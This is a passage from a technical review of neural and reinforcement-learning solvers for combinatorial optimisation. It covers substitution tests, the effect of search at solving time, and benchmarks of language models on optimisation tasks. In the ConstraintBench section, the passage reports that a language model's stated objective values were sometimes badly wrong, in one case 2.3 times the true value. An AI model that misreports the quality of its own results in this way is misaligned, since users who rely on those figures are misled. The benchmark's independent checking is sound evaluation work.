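*Nearly Optimal Steiner Trees* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of what a network has to learn in this problem. Three terminals A, B and C are 5 units apart, and a fourth node D is 3 units from each. The shortest tree connecting the terminals runs through D and has a total length of 9.

A simple algorithm starts at A and repeatedly adds the shortest path to the nearest terminal that isn't connected yet. It adds two paths of length 5, for a total of 10. The resulting tree leaves out D because D isn't on any of the shortest paths. If a network predicts that D belongs in the tree, the algorithm can treat D as another terminal and find the tree of length 9.

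In Feng and colleagues' two baselines, a network predicts which extra nodes are useful, and an algorithm of this type, named after Takahashi and Matsuyama, builds the tree. The two networks were trained differently, yet the baselines have the same average gap, standard deviation and running time on each of the two sets, which total 73 instances. Either the predictions made no difference, in which case 14.0% and 13.1% are the gaps of the simple algorithm alone, or someone copied the figures from one row to the other. Either way, the benchmark does not show what reinforcement learning contributed.

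In a separate experiment, Feng and colleagues trained two graph networks to predict the extra nodes in solutions from SCIP-Jack, an exact solver. They trained one on Euclidean graphs, where the cost of a link is the distance between two points on a map, and the other on non-Euclidean graphs. They measured success by the F1 score, which is high only if a network finds most of the right nodes and selects few wrong ones. The network trained on Euclidean graphs quickly reached a high score, but the other made no progress. Feng and colleagues conclude that such networks rely on local patterns and cannot really capture global structure, which they call a fundamental limitation.

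This may be right, but the two sets of graphs differ in more than geometry. The paper's non-Euclidean training graphs are hypercubes with perturbed link costs. In a hypercube of six dimensions, each node stands for a string of six zeros and ones, and links join strings that differ in one place. Every node has the same number of links, so the shape of the graph doesn't indicate which nodes belong in the tree. Many trees can also have nearly the same cost. SCIP-Jack returns only one of them, and a network that picks the nodes of a different, equally good tree gets a low F1 score.

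The labels may be poor, because SCIP-Jack cannot solve most of the benchmark's hard Steiner instances within an hour, and the training hypercubes resemble the hardest of them. Distance is not an obvious obstacle, since no two nodes in these training graphs are more than ten links apart.

Other results count against the strongest version of the claim. *Vulcan* (2021) had already applied a graph network with reinforcement learning to Steiner trees in general graphs. Ahmed and colleagues combined a supervised graph network with tree search and consistently beat a standard approximation algorithm on many types of graph, including random ones without geometry. The search, which ran 800 to 1,200 simulations per step, may explain part of the improvement.

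Feng and colleagues' own test on the asymmetric travelling salesman problem, where the trip from A to B can be longer than the trip back, also shows that missing geometry doesn't prevent a network from finding good solutions. RRNCO, a network designed for this kind of problem, had a gap of only 1.4% with 131 cities, although the gap rose to 15.5% with 323 to 932 cities. A better test of the locality claim would use non-Euclidean graphs with one clearly best tree and compare the total weights of the resulting trees rather than the choice of nodes.

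### Hardware, training and the choice of instances

The hardware favours the neural solvers, although Feng and colleagues call the comparison "a truly level playing field" in their conference slides. Each solver runs on one processor core for up to an hour, but only the neural solvers also use a graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000. Commercial classical solvers such as Gurobi can normally use many cores. The neural solvers' large gaps are more convincing given this advantage.

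The classical solvers also don't always use their full hour. LKH-3 typically stopped after 21 seconds on the hard travelling salesman instances, with an average gap of 2.9%. Longer runs might have reduced that gap.

The hour excludes training, as well as the decades of manual work behind the classical solvers. Training matters more when solving a few instances than when solving many similar ones. In Afifi's vehicle routing tests, networks could make up for the energy used in training when compared with a long heuristic run, but shorter heuristic runs that met the same quality requirement still used less energy than the networks.

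Training data is a less visible problem. The slides list standardised training instances among the benchmark's advantages, but Feng and colleagues ran most of the neural solvers with weights that the solvers' developers had published. For vehicle routing, SIL's weights came from training on instances with 1,000 customers and DeepACO's on instances with 500, while the hard instances have between 3,000 and 30,000. The results show how well existing networks perform on such instances. Retraining the networks might improve the results considerably, as it did for Lei and colleagues' packing agent.

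Feng and colleagues also chose many instances because they are hard for classical solvers. They left out some large real-world graphs, including one with 26,475 nodes, because the classical solver solved them in seconds. Many of the hard instances are artificial, including the hypercubes, the graphs with planted independent sets and the travelling salesman maps. A delivery company's daily routes may be much easier for both kinds of solver, so the gaps on the hard set are a poor guide to how well a network would do on such routes.

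## Replacing the learned part with random numbers or a simple rule

Many learned solvers combine a network with a hand-designed search, as DeepACO does when it passes its routes to HGS. A small gap to the optimum doesn't show that learning helped these solvers, because the search might have found equally good solutions without the network.

A substitution test separates the two. Researchers replace the network's output with random numbers or a simple rule, leave the search unchanged, and compare the results. Suppose a system has a gap of 1%. If the gap rises to 5% with random numbers, the network is worth 4 percentage points. If it stays at 1%, the search is doing all the work. (The masked random policy can't show this, because it replaces the whole agent.)

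### Random scores in a tree search

*What's Wrong with Deep Learning in Tree Search for Combinatorial Optimization* (Böther, Kißig and colleagues, 2022) tested a popular method for the maximum independent set problem. The method, introduced by Zhuwen Li, Qifeng Chen and Vladlen Koltun in 2018, trains a graph network on solved examples, not by reinforcement learning, to score how likely each node is to belong to the best set. A tree search then adds nodes in order of their scores and excludes their neighbours. When the search reaches a node it has already excluded, it saves the partial solution and later continues from there with new scores. The network produces 32 sets of scores each time, so every partial solution can lead to 32 others.

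The full system also borrows two techniques from KaMIS, the classical solver that FrontierCO uses for this problem. Reduction uses logic to decide whether some nodes belong in the solution. For example, if a node has only one neighbour, the search can include it, because replacing the neighbour with it never makes a set smaller. Local search then improves finished solutions through small exchanges.

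Böther and colleagues rewrote the program and replaced every score with a random number between 0 and 1. They ran the same test on Learning What to Defer (LwD), an agent trained with PPO, without reduction or local search. Both networks were trained on SATLIB, a collection of hard logic problems converted into graphs. The table shows the average size of the sets found, so larger is better.

| Graphs | Tree search, trained | Tree search, random | LwD, trained | LwD, random | KaMIS |
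|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SATLIB | 426.4 | 426.5 | 423.5 | 144.9 | 426.6 |
| Random, 700 to 800 nodes | 43.9 | 44.0 | 33.7 | 8.9 | 44.6 |
| Vertex cover benchmark | 44.5 | 44.6 | 36.0 | 9.8 | 45.0 |
| DIMACS competition | 76.6 | 76.5 | 70.1 | 35.8 | 76.8 |
| Protein networks | 1,002.7 | 1,002.8 | 1,001.5 | 251.6 | 1,002.8 |

The tree search did slightly better with random numbers than with the trained network on four of the five collections. On SATLIB, its gap to KaMIS was 0.05% with the trained network and 0.03% with random numbers, so the small gap is not evidence that learning helped.

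The network had learned something, though, since the basic search without reduction or local search found 37.1 nodes on the random graphs with the network and 33.7 with random numbers. Adding reduction and local search raised both figures to about 44, and the network's advantage disappeared. On SATLIB, the basic search with the trained network found a solution for only 2 of the 500 graphs in 30 seconds.

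Random numbers cut LwD's sets by between a half and three quarters. Böther and colleagues conclude that here the network is responsible for the quality of the solutions, which is encouraging for reinforcement learning. But random numbers are an unusually bad substitute in this system. At each stage, LwD includes, excludes or postpones each undecided node, so random outputs exclude many nodes that could still have joined the set. On random graphs with 50 to 100 nodes, LwD with random outputs found 8.6 nodes, while the basic tree search with random scores found 19.1. The trained LwD found 20.4, and the optimum was 20.8. Most of LwD's drop therefore comes from how it uses the random numbers. (The tree search did take about five seconds per graph, compared with a quarter of a second for the trained LwD.)

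The same caution applies to routing agents that build a single tour without search. Replacing the attention model's scores with random numbers would turn it into the masked random policy, which even random insertion beats easily. A sensible rule is usually a harder test for a network than random numbers.

### Distance instead of a network

For travelling salesman instances with hundreds or thousands of cities, several methods use a network to produce a heatmap, a table that scores each possible leg by how likely it is to belong to a good tour. A Monte Carlo tree search then starts from a random tour and repeatedly replaces some legs with others, favouring replacements with high scores. It also raises the scores of legs that led to shorter tours.

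Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, replaced the network with a formula they call SoftDist:

score(i, j) = exp(−d(i, j)/τ) / Σ exp(−d(i, k)/τ)

Here d is the distance between two cities, and the sum runs over every city k other than i. The only adjustable number, τ, controls how strongly the formula favours short legs. Xia and colleagues tried different values on separate maps and kept the one that led the search to the shortest tours. For 1,000 cities it was 0.0051. With that value, if a city had just three possible neighbours, at distances of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, their scores would be 86%, 12% and 2%.

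The table shows the gaps with the default search settings and with the settings introduced with UTSP, one of the networks. The all-equal heatmap gives every leg the same tiny score.

| Heatmap | Training | 500 cities | 1,000 cities | 10,000 cities | 500, UTSP settings | 1,000, UTSP settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIFUSCO | Solved examples | 0.51% | 1.18% | 2.77% | 0.90% | 1.56% |
| Att-GCN | Solved examples | 1.64% | 2.37% | 3.80% | 1.02% | 1.58% |
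| DIMES | Reinforcement learning | 1.77% | 2.44% | 3.23% | 1.26% | 2.11% |
| UTSP | Unsupervised | 3.41% | 4.40% | not reported | 1.09% | 1.65% |
| SoftDist | One tuned number | 1.44% | 2.20% | 3.13% | 1.03% | 1.73% |
| All equal | None | not reported | not reported | not reported | 1.06% | 1.85% |

With the default settings, the formula beats every network except DIFUSCO. DIMES is the only one of these networks trained by reinforcement learning, and with UTSP's settings it does worse than a heatmap that contains no information.

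Xia and colleagues blame the training objective. DIMES learned to produce scores from which a simple sampling procedure draws short tours, but at test time a quite different search uses those scores. Xia and colleagues, by contrast, tuned τ on the search's own results. If they are right, the problem is a reward that leaves out the search, rather than reinforcement learning itself. Including the search would mean running it inside the training loop, which would be slow.

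Min (2024), one of UTSP's developers, disputes the comparison in *Comment on paper*, objecting that Xia and colleagues tuned SoftDist but none of the networks, and that they counted the time for reading and writing files only for UTSP. Min also points out that UTSP beats SoftDist on 1,000 cities (1.65% against 1.73%). The objection about tuning is fair. But SoftDist wins on 500 cities in the same test, and both methods are within about 0.2 percentage points of the all-equal heatmap, so both contribute very little. *Beyond the Heatmap* (2024) later tuned the search itself and replaced SoftDist with a rule that has nothing to tune. The rule scores a leg by how often good tours connect a city to its nearest neighbour, its second nearest, and so on.

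The search is not especially strong either. Xia and colleagues ran LKH-3 on the same processor for the same time, and their figures imply that its gap was about 0.09% on 1,000 cities, far below that of any heatmap.

### The networks in FrontierCO

Feng and colleagues removed the network from some of FrontierCO's solvers and ran what was left on the easy instances. The third comparison in the table comes from the first version of their paper.

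| Problem | Solver with network | Trained by reinforcement learning? | Primal gap | Without the network | Primal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | DIFUSCO | No | 4.19% | 2-opt | 20.09% |
| Facility location | GCNN | No | 3.22% | SCIP | 6.50% |
| Vehicle routing | DeepACO | Yes | 4.42% | Plain ant colony search | 4.22% |

DIFUSCO gains the most, but 2-opt is a weak baseline. 2-opt repeatedly removes two legs of a tour and reconnects the pieces if that makes the tour shorter, and its tours are about as long as those of the nearest-neighbour rule. In the heatmap tests, which compared DIFUSCO with the simple rule SoftDist under a stronger search, DIFUSCO led by about one percentage point or less.

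GCNN halves the gap of SCIP, an open-source exact solver, but still falls well short of Gurobi. Feng and colleagues conclude that networks can improve fairly weak algorithms, but that it is unclear whether they can improve strong ones.

DeepACO is the only solver of the three trained by reinforcement learning, and its network appears to make the routes slightly worse. In ant colony search, many simulated ants build routes at random, and legs from good routes become more likely in later rounds. DeepACO's network supplies the initial preferences among legs. Feng and colleagues caution that HGS post-processing complicates this comparison. HGS can turn good and bad starting routes into final routes of nearly the same length, so the preferences may have been useful even though they made no visible difference once HGS had finished. A comparison without HGS would show whether they helped.

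### Greedy algorithms on independent set

A simple rule can also replace an entire learned method. For independent sets, the usual rule is degree-based greedy, which adds the node with the fewest links to the set, deletes that node and its neighbours from the graph, and repeats until no nodes remain.

Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022), in *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, compared the greedy algorithm with a graph neural network by Martin Schuetz and colleagues at Amazon. The network trains without solved examples or reinforcement learning, by minimising a penalty for linked nodes in the chosen set minus the set's size. Both methods were tested on random graphs in which every node has exactly three or five neighbours. With five neighbours, the greedy algorithm's sets were 6% larger. On graphs with a million nodes, the greedy algorithm was more than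 10,000 times faster. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi propose it as the minimum that any new method should beat.

Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2023) respond in *Reply to* that sparse random graphs suit greedy algorithms and don't resemble real networks, which often have a few nodes with very many links. On another problem with denser graphs, their neural network was typically within about 1% of the best method. They also changed its design and raised the penalty, after which the sets it found reached 94.7% of a theoretical upper bound on graphs with three neighbours per node. They say this matches the greedy algorithm, although a small difference remained on graphs with five.

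A method that only ties with the greedy algorithm is still well short of the optimum. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi report that simulated annealing, a standard randomised search, reaches 98.4% of the same bound, and that the true optimum is probably near 99.0%. Schuetz and colleagues reply that such searches typically can't handle millions of nodes. Both sides may be right, but about graphs of different sizes. In 2026, a group including Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi released the harder random benchmarks that the two had called for. Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues found that classical algorithms still outperform graph networks on them, in *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2026).

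In *Unrealized Expectations*, Wu, Zhao and Arora (2025) make a comparison that is more relevant to reinforcement learning. They retrained LwD, this time on 4,000 graphs of the same kind as each test set. They also trained LTFT, which picks one node at a time and learns through GFlowNets, a method related to reinforcement learning that aims to sample good solutions more often than bad ones. The third network was DIFUSCO. The greedy algorithm and the three networks each kept the best of 20 attempts. The table shows how far their sets fell short of those from ReduMIS, a version of KaMIS, calculated from the average set sizes.

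| Graphs | Greedy | LwD | LTFT | DIFUSCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1,000 nodes, 30 links per node | 7.8% | 3.3% | 8.4% | 12.2% |
| Random, 1,000 nodes, 100 links per node | 9.0% | 4.1% | 8.6% | 16.9% |
| Random, 3,000 nodes, 30 links per node | 8.4% | 4.0% | 8.9% | 16.2% |
| Hard "RB" graphs, 800 to 1,200 nodes | 8.8% | 24.2% | 10.8% | 15.7% |

LwD's gap on the random graphs is roughly half the greedy algorithm's, so its network has learned more than that simple rule. On the RB graphs, which come from a model designed to produce hard instances, LwD does far worse than the greedy algorithm, even though it was trained on such graphs.

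Wu and colleagues found that LTFT performs much like the greedy algorithm because, over many hours of training on a graphics card, it learned to follow mostly the same rule, which is to pick the node with the fewest remaining links. On most random graphs with at least 30 links per node, it did this in over 85% of its steps. Where it did so less often, it performed worse than the greedy algorithm.

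Solvers such as ReduMIS can remove nodes they have already chosen, so they have no comparable order of choices. Wu and colleagues reconstruct one by repeatedly picking, from the finished set, the node with the fewest remaining links, then deleting it and its neighbours from the graph. They check how often that node also had the fewest links of all the nodes left. ReduMIS often departs from the greedy rule in the first third of this order but mostly agrees with it later, and LwD shows the same pattern. If a network can help on this problem, it is probably with the early choices. Wu and colleagues suggest letting a network choose a few nodes and leaving the rest to the greedy rule.

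On the graphs with 1,000 nodes and 30 links per node, adding local search to the networks increased the size of DIFUSCO's sets by 6.9 nodes but LwD's by only 0.2. DIFUSCO then averaged 150.6 nodes, still fewer than the 152.8 that the greedy algorithm averaged with the same local search. ReduMIS found 163.8.

On real networks, nearly every method tied, including the greedy algorithm, because the Reddit and scientific collaboration graphs in this test were too easy to show any difference.

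### A linear formula for maximum cut

The maximum cut problem is to divide the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. ECO-DQN, a widely cited reinforcement learning agent, moves one node at a time from one group to the other. Its inputs include features closely related to Tabu Search, a classical method that makes the best available move but temporarily forbids reversing recent ones.

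*Unveiling the Limits of Learned Local Search Heuristics* (2023) replaced ECO-DQN's graph network with a linear formula that uses only the Tabu-related features. The simplified agent, SoftTabu, showed no discernible difference in performance from ECO-DQN. The instances may have been too easy for the network to matter, or both agents may have learned much the same strategy. The formula's weights still have to be learned, so this test shows only that the network was unnecessary.

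*A Benchmark for Maximum Cut* (2024) repeated the substitution with a similar result and also ran Tabu Search, a classical method, by itself. Tabu Search beat every learned method in the benchmark except ANYCSP, a reinforcement learning agent. Two older and better-known reinforcement learning agents lost to Tabu Search, and one of them, S2V-DQN, often lost even to a simple greedy rule.

### Substitution tests from 2025 and 2026

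Some developers now run these tests on their own or competing systems. *Geometric Algorithms for Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Constraints* (2025) examined UCOM2, an unsupervised method, on the maximum coverage problem, where the task is to choose a fixed number of sets that cover as much as possible. Setting the network's output to zero gave nearly the same results. The paper attributes the results to a greedy step, which is known to work well on this problem because each set adds less coverage the later it is chosen. It therefore classifies UCOM2 as a method without learning.

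Other networks have outperformed random replacements. *Small Shifts, Large Gains* (2026) trained a network, partly by reinforcement learning, to modify a map slightly before a classical rule builds a tour on it. Different modifications lead the rule to different tours, and only the best is kept. The network's modifications worked better than random ones. However, random modifications can badly distort the map, according to the paper, so they may be a weak substitute, like the random outputs in LwD.

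The same problem affects a more dramatic result in *Self-Supervised Combinatorial Optimization with Constraints via Frank-Wolfe* (2026), which replaced a network's scores for the legs of a tour with random noise added to the solution of a relaxed problem that allows fractional legs. On 1,000 cities, the average tour length was 25.03 with the network and 65.51 with the noise, even though the noisy version kept the best of ten attempts. On 50 cities, the averages were 5.79 and 5.93.

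Much of this difference probably comes from the amount of noise. A map with 1,000 cities has 499,500 possible legs, of which a tour uses 1,000. If every leg receives noise with the paper's standard deviation of 0.2, about 3,100 useless legs score above 0.5. With 50 cities, only about seven do. The noise therefore obscures the relaxed solution on large maps. The relaxed solution without noise would be a much better test of what the network adds.

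*Fast Neural Combinatorial Optimization via Parallel Oracles* (2026) uses a stronger substitute, an untrained version of the network with the same hand-designed features, search and sampled nodes. The problem is to find 100 nodes in a graph with as many links among them as possible. Training increased the average number of links by 30.9%, while sampling five times as many nodes without training increased it by only 7%. The benefit varied greatly between graphs. Training raised the number of links from 841 to 2,184 on a graph of YouTube users, but only from 4,135 to 4,144 on a graph of Stanford's web pages.

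## Many attempts instead of one: how search at solving time changes the gap

Researchers often measure an agent's gap on one greedy solution per instance, although many users could wait longer. *Simulation-guided Beam Search for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (Choo, Kwon and colleagues, 2022) points out that companies are often willing to wait up to several days for a good solution.

Even a result labeled "greedy" can come from many attempts. Choo and colleagues give POMO's greedy gap on 100-city maps as 0.14%, but that is the gap for the best of 800 tours.

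### Four ways to use the extra time

The simplest strategy is to sample many solutions from the policy and keep the best. On the four-city square, the masked random policy finds the optimal tour a third of the time, so the best of ten random tours is optimal 98% of the time. On larger problems the returns diminish quickly. Bae (2026), in *When Does Reallocating a Sampling Budget Pay?*, found that the average gap of the best of k sampled tours closely follows

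gap(k) = a + b / k^α

where a, b and α differ from map to map. With a = 1%, b = 4% and α = 0.5, for example, the gap is 5% after one sample, 1.4% after 100 and 1.2% after 400. Under this formula, no number of samples brings it below 1%.

Choo and colleagues' simulation-guided beam search (SGBS) is a form of tree search. It keeps a few partial solutions and repeats three steps:

1. Expansion: extend each partial solution with the few next moves that have the highest probabilities.
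2. Simulation: complete each extended solution greedily and measure its cost.
3. Pruning: keep the partial solutions whose completed versions cost least.

Suppose a network at corner A of the square assigns 60% probability to the diagonal move to C and 30% to the move to B. Greedy decoding moves to C and ends with a tour of length 4.83. A search that tries the two most probable moves also completes a tour that starts with the move to B. If the network continues from B to C, that tour has length 4, so the search keeps the move to B.

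A third strategy is to keep training the network on the test instance itself. Bello and colleagues introduced this as active search in *Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Reinforcement Learning* (2016). It can start from an untrained network, much like Tassel and colleagues' scheduling agents. Berto and colleagues note that it is often very slow because it adjusts all the network's weights for each instance. *Efficient Active Search for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2021) describes a faster version that changes only a small subset of the weights.

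*Combinatorial Optimization with Policy Adaptation using Latent Space Search* (Chalumeau, Bonnet and colleagues, 2023) introduces COMPASS, which keeps its network's weights fixed at solving time. The network takes 16 extra numbers between −1 and 1 as input, and different numbers produce different policies. For each training instance, the researchers draw many sets of numbers, have the network build a solution with each, and train it only on the best one. As training continues, different sets come to suit different kinds of instance.

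To solve a new instance, COMPASS draws sets of numbers from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts the distribution towards the sets that gave the best solutions, widening or narrowing it as it goes. This standard method, called CMA-ES, takes almost no time compared with building the solutions.

### Routing and scheduling with 1,600 attempts

Chalumeau and colleagues gave each search method 1,600 attempts per instance. In routing, each attempt builds a tour from every possible starting point, so 1,600 attempts on a 100-city map produce 160,000 tours. The networks had trained on 100 cities, 100 customers, or job shops with 10 jobs and 10 machines. The table shows their gaps to the solutions from Concorde, LKH-3 and OR-Tools, respectively.

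| Method | 100 cities | 200 cities | 200 customers | 10×10 job shop | 20×15 job shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.40% | 2.30% | 5.99% | not reported | not reported |
| Sampling | 0.19% | 2.51% | 6.26% | 6.7% | 11.7% |
| Efficient active search | 0.16% | 0.67% | 2.46% | 6.3% | 11.3% |
| COMPASS | 0.002% | 0.35% | 2.10% | 4.7% | 10.4% |

Sampling helped on the sizes used in training but did worse than greedy decoding on larger maps. Choo and colleagues also found sampling worse with 200 customers, with a gap of 6.48% compared with 5.19% for greedy decoding. This is probably because longer tours give sampling more chances to make a bad move. If each sampled move has a 1% chance of being bad, a tour of 100 moves has a 37% chance of avoiding every bad move, but a tour of 200 moves has only a 13% chance.

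The variety of attempts can matter more than their number. With 100 cities, 160,000 sampled tours gave a gap of 0.19%, while Choo and colleagues' 800 greedy tours on rotated and mirrored maps gave a gap of 0.14%.

Search can also narrow the gap a lot on unfamiliar problem sizes if it builds on its earlier results. In *Efficient Decoder Scaling Strategy for Neural Routing Solvers* (2026), repeatedly removing and rebuilding parts of a tour cut a network's gap on 1,000-city maps from 2.27% to 0.48%. The largest network got below 0.1%, although the test had only 16 maps.

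COMPASS almost closes the gap on 100 cities, but it took two hours to solve the 10,000 maps, while Concorde solved them all exactly in 82 minutes. The hardware differed, since COMPASS ran on TPUs. On vehicle routing with 100 customers, COMPASS's average cost is 0.36% lower than LKH-3's but 0.20% higher than that of the HGS solutions Choo and colleagues used as their reference.

In scheduling, most of the gap remains after search. Even with COMPASS, the gap is 4.7% on the smallest instances, and the search took three hours, while OR-Tools took 37 seconds. On the 20×15 instances, COMPASS was ten times faster than OR-Tools, but its schedules were 10.4% longer. The sampling row for job shops shows the network from Jumanji, whose own paper gives no gap for this problem.

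### Seventeen multi-agent tasks

Chalumeau, Rajaonarivonivelomanantsoa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Breaking the Performance Ceiling in Reinforcement Learning requires Inference Strategies* that studies of search strategies have mostly used benchmarks on which a single attempt already achieves over 95% of optimal performance, leaving little room for meaningful gains. This criticism fits the travelling salesman results well, but the job-shop results leave plenty of room for improvement.

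Their own study uses 17 tasks chosen because no existing method did well on them. Thirteen come from Robot Warehouse, where robots deliver shelves without colliding. Two come from SMACv2, where a team fights battles based on the video game StarCraft, and two come from Connector, the wiring puzzle in Jumanji. In all 17, several agents have to cooperate while each sees only part of the situation.

The researchers trained three algorithms until they stopped improving. Sable, which chooses the agents' actions one after another, performed best. They then gave each search strategy 30 seconds per instance on one graphics chip, with 64 attempts running in parallel. This allowed Sable with COMPASS about 1,700 to 13,000 attempts, depending on the task.

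For tasks with a clear win, the score is the share of episodes won. For other tasks, it is the total reward, rescaled so that 1 is the best result observed. A score of 1 in the warehouse is therefore not a proven optimum. The table shows six of the tasks, with improvements calculated from the scores.

| Task | One attempt | COMPASS, 30 seconds | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra-large warehouse, 4 robots, hard | 0.394 | 0.892 | 126% |
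| Large warehouse, 8 robots | 0.496 | 0.953 | 92% |
| Small warehouse, 4 robots | 0.728 | 0.963 | 32% |
| StarCraft, 10 units | 0.852 | 0.977 | 15% |
| Connector, 10 × 10, 10 agents | 0.500 | 0.953 | 91% |
| Connector, 15 × 15, 23 agents | 0.078 | 0.867 | 1,012% |

Chalumeau and colleagues report an average improvement of 45% over the best single-attempt results and a maximum of 126%. These percentages are relative to the old score, so they become very large when that score is low. They don't measure how much of the gap to a proved optimum was closed.

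The published maximum also doesn't match the last row of the table. All 17 improvements average about 110% when calculated from the paper's listed scores. The published figures probably use a different score for Connector and StarCraft, such as the total reward, which would give credit for partly solved boards.

Some of the improvement may be impossible to achieve in one attempt. An agent that sees only part of the warehouse can't know what is happening elsewhere, but a search that replays the same instance thousands of times can find actions that happen to work. This resembles the difference between online and offline packing. COMPASS also had an extra training phase of 100 million steps, so its lead over the original policy isn't entirely due to search.

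Plain sampling needs no such phase. On Craftax, a difficult single-agent game, 30 seconds of sampling raised the score from 18.8% to 25.8% of the maximum.

### The best strategy at each budget

Chalumeau and colleagues then tested Sable with all four strategies for up to 300 seconds, at seven levels of parallelism ranging from 4 to 256 attempts. They used 128 instances of each of 17 tasks, for a total of 60,928 evaluated episodes.

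| Budget or task | Result |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds, 64 in parallel, all tasks | COMPASS leads, and sampling beats fine-tuning |
| Under 100 seconds, fewer than 10 in parallel | SGBS leads on some large-warehouse tasks |
| 300 seconds, 64 or more in parallel, eight hardest tasks | COMPASS leads, and fine-tuning clearly beats sampling |
| Connector, 10 × 10 | Fine-tuning slightly beats COMPASS |

Fine-tuning does badly under short time limits partly because updating the network takes time. On one large-warehouse task, it completed 1,280 attempts in 30 seconds, compared with 3,008 for sampling. Comparing the two methods at equal numbers of attempts would not account for this extra time.

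### Random moves with the same budget

If an agent has a thousand attempts, the random policy should have a thousand too. On 50-city maps this hardly changes the comparison. The distance between two random points has a standard deviation of about 0.248. If the 50 legs of a random tour were independent, the tour's length would have a standard deviation of 0.248 × √50, or 1.75. The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations below the mean, which gives

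26.07 − 3.24 × 1.75 ≈ 20.4

The optimum is about 5.7, so the best of 1,000 random tours still has a gap of about 260%. By the same approximation, a million tours would bring the best length down only to about 17.5. These figures are probably too low, because the legs aren't independent. Every tour of a map has to visit its remote cities, so tours of the same map vary less in length, and the best of 1,000 is probably closer to 21.

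Small puzzles are different because even random moves sometimes solve them. In Estermann and colleagues' tests on 3 × 3 Netslide, random moves solved 11.0% of episodes and DreamerV3 solved 22.4%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of 64 attempts would succeed 99.9% of the time with random moves and almost always with DreamerV3, so the agent's lead would nearly vanish. The real figures are lower because some puzzles are harder than others, but a single-attempt comparison could still greatly overstate the agent's practical advantage.

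Chalumeau and colleagues' 2025 study does not include a random policy given the same 30-second budget. Robots acting at random would probably still do badly in the warehouse, where a delivery takes a long series of correct actions, but the comparison would show how much making many attempts helps by itself.

Garmendia, Ceberio and Mendiburu (2026), in *Enabling Population-Based Architectures for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, tested random choices at an equal budget, though only in one part of their system. One of their networks improves 20 solutions at once, and when a solution stops improving, another network builds a replacement. They compared these learned replacements with random ones on the maximum cut problem, using five minutes per graph. On random graphs, the search cut an average of 24,232 links without replacements, 24,270 with random ones and 24,275 with learned ones. Random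 replacements therefore gave almost 90% of the benefit of learned ones.

### Classical solvers with the same budget

Classical solvers also improve when given more time. Garmendia and colleagues gave their full system and several classical methods one minute per graph. On maximum cut, their system beat the best classical method by 0.13% on random graphs and by less than 0.01% on the harder RB graphs. On maximum independent set, it found sets that were 0.9% larger than KaMIS's on random graphs but 5.1% smaller on RB graphs.

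Although the methods had the same one-minute limit, they did not have equal computing power. The networks ran on an NVIDIA A100 graphics card, while the classical methods ran on Intel Xeon X5650 processors, a model from 2010. The networks' small leads on maximum cut might disappear if the classical methods ran on newer processors.

Which method does better can also depend on the time limit. *N(CO)²* (2026) compared a fine-tuned network with an exact solver on orienteering with uncertain travel times. The exact solver did better on smaller graphs, but the network found better routes within the time limit on graphs with 225 and 280 nodes. Given enough time, the exact solver would do better on those graphs too.

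A little classical search can do more than many extra samples. Bae drew 100 tours per map from the attention model on a mixture of uniform and clustered maps, and the best had an average gap of 28.2%. The gap fell to 24.3% when more of the samples went to maps where they seemed likely to help. With the samples still evenly divided, applying 2-opt to the best tour reduced the gap to 2.5% and took about 3 milliseconds. Applying 2-opt to all 100 tours reduced it to 1.0%.

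2-opt is a weak method by itself, so the network probably supplied useful starting tours. Running 2-opt on 100 random tours would have shown how much the network's tours helped.

### When search is possible

All these strategies depend on scoring each attempt before committing to one. A tour's length can be calculated exactly, but a simulated warehouse or factory only approximates the real one, and a long search tends to pick solutions whose scores are inflated by the simulator's errors. If 1,000 plans are equally good and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 1%, the best-looking plan will seem about 3.2% better than it is. An agent that packs real boxes as they arrive can't go back and try again, and some applications need an answer almost instantly, which leaves little time for search.

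*Self-Supervised Combinatorial Optimization with Constraints via Frank-Wolfe* leaves repeated sampling out of its comparisons because search can hide how good a network is. But a network's results without search don't reliably show how well it will do with search. When Choo and colleagues combined SGBS with efficient active search, networks trained for too long beforehand gave worse final solutions, so the team stopped training early.

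## Language models: finding a feasible answer and finding a good one

Researchers designed the agents described so far for particular kinds of problem. A general language model can instead start from a description of the problem in words. It writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it is also a policy, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Developers first train these models to imitate text, and many then use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers.

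Language models usually generate answers without a mask to block invalid moves, so their routes can visit a city twice, skip one or overload a vehicle. Studies of these models therefore report both the optimality gap and the feasibility rate, which is the share of answers that satisfy every constraint.

A language model can write out a solution directly, with or without extra training on that kind of problem (fine-tuning), or it can write a program that searches for one.

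### Direct answers in ConstraintBench

In *ConstraintBench*, Tso, Schmittou and colleagues (2026) gave six models 200 tasks, 20 from each of ten kinds of problem. The models were GPT-5.2-pro, GPT-5.2 and o4-mini from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from Google. Each had one attempt per task, without a solver or feedback.

The researchers first ran the exact solver Gurobi on every task and discarded any task for which it could not prove its solution optimal in time. The gaps are therefore measured from the true optimum, but only for problems that an exact solver can finish. A separate program checked each constraint and recalculated the objective from the model's decisions, because the models' own figures were sometimes badly wrong. On one task, GPT-5.2-pro reported an objective value 2.3 times the true one.

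GPT-5.2-pro had the highest feasibility rate, 65.0%, and came within 0.1% of the optimum on 30.5% of all tasks. The table combines the results of the six models on eight of the ten kinds of problem, with 120 answers for each.

| Problem | Feasible answers | Within 1% of the optimum | Median gap of feasible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 102 | 2 | 9.41% |
| Production mix | 100 | 87 | 0.03% |
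| Job shop | 92 | 41 | 1.32% |
| Shift scheduling | 85 | 62 | 0.00% |
| Vehicle routing | 50 | 3 | 9.85% |
| Bin packing | 32 | 17 | 0.00% |
| Project planning | 10 | 3 | 4.35% |
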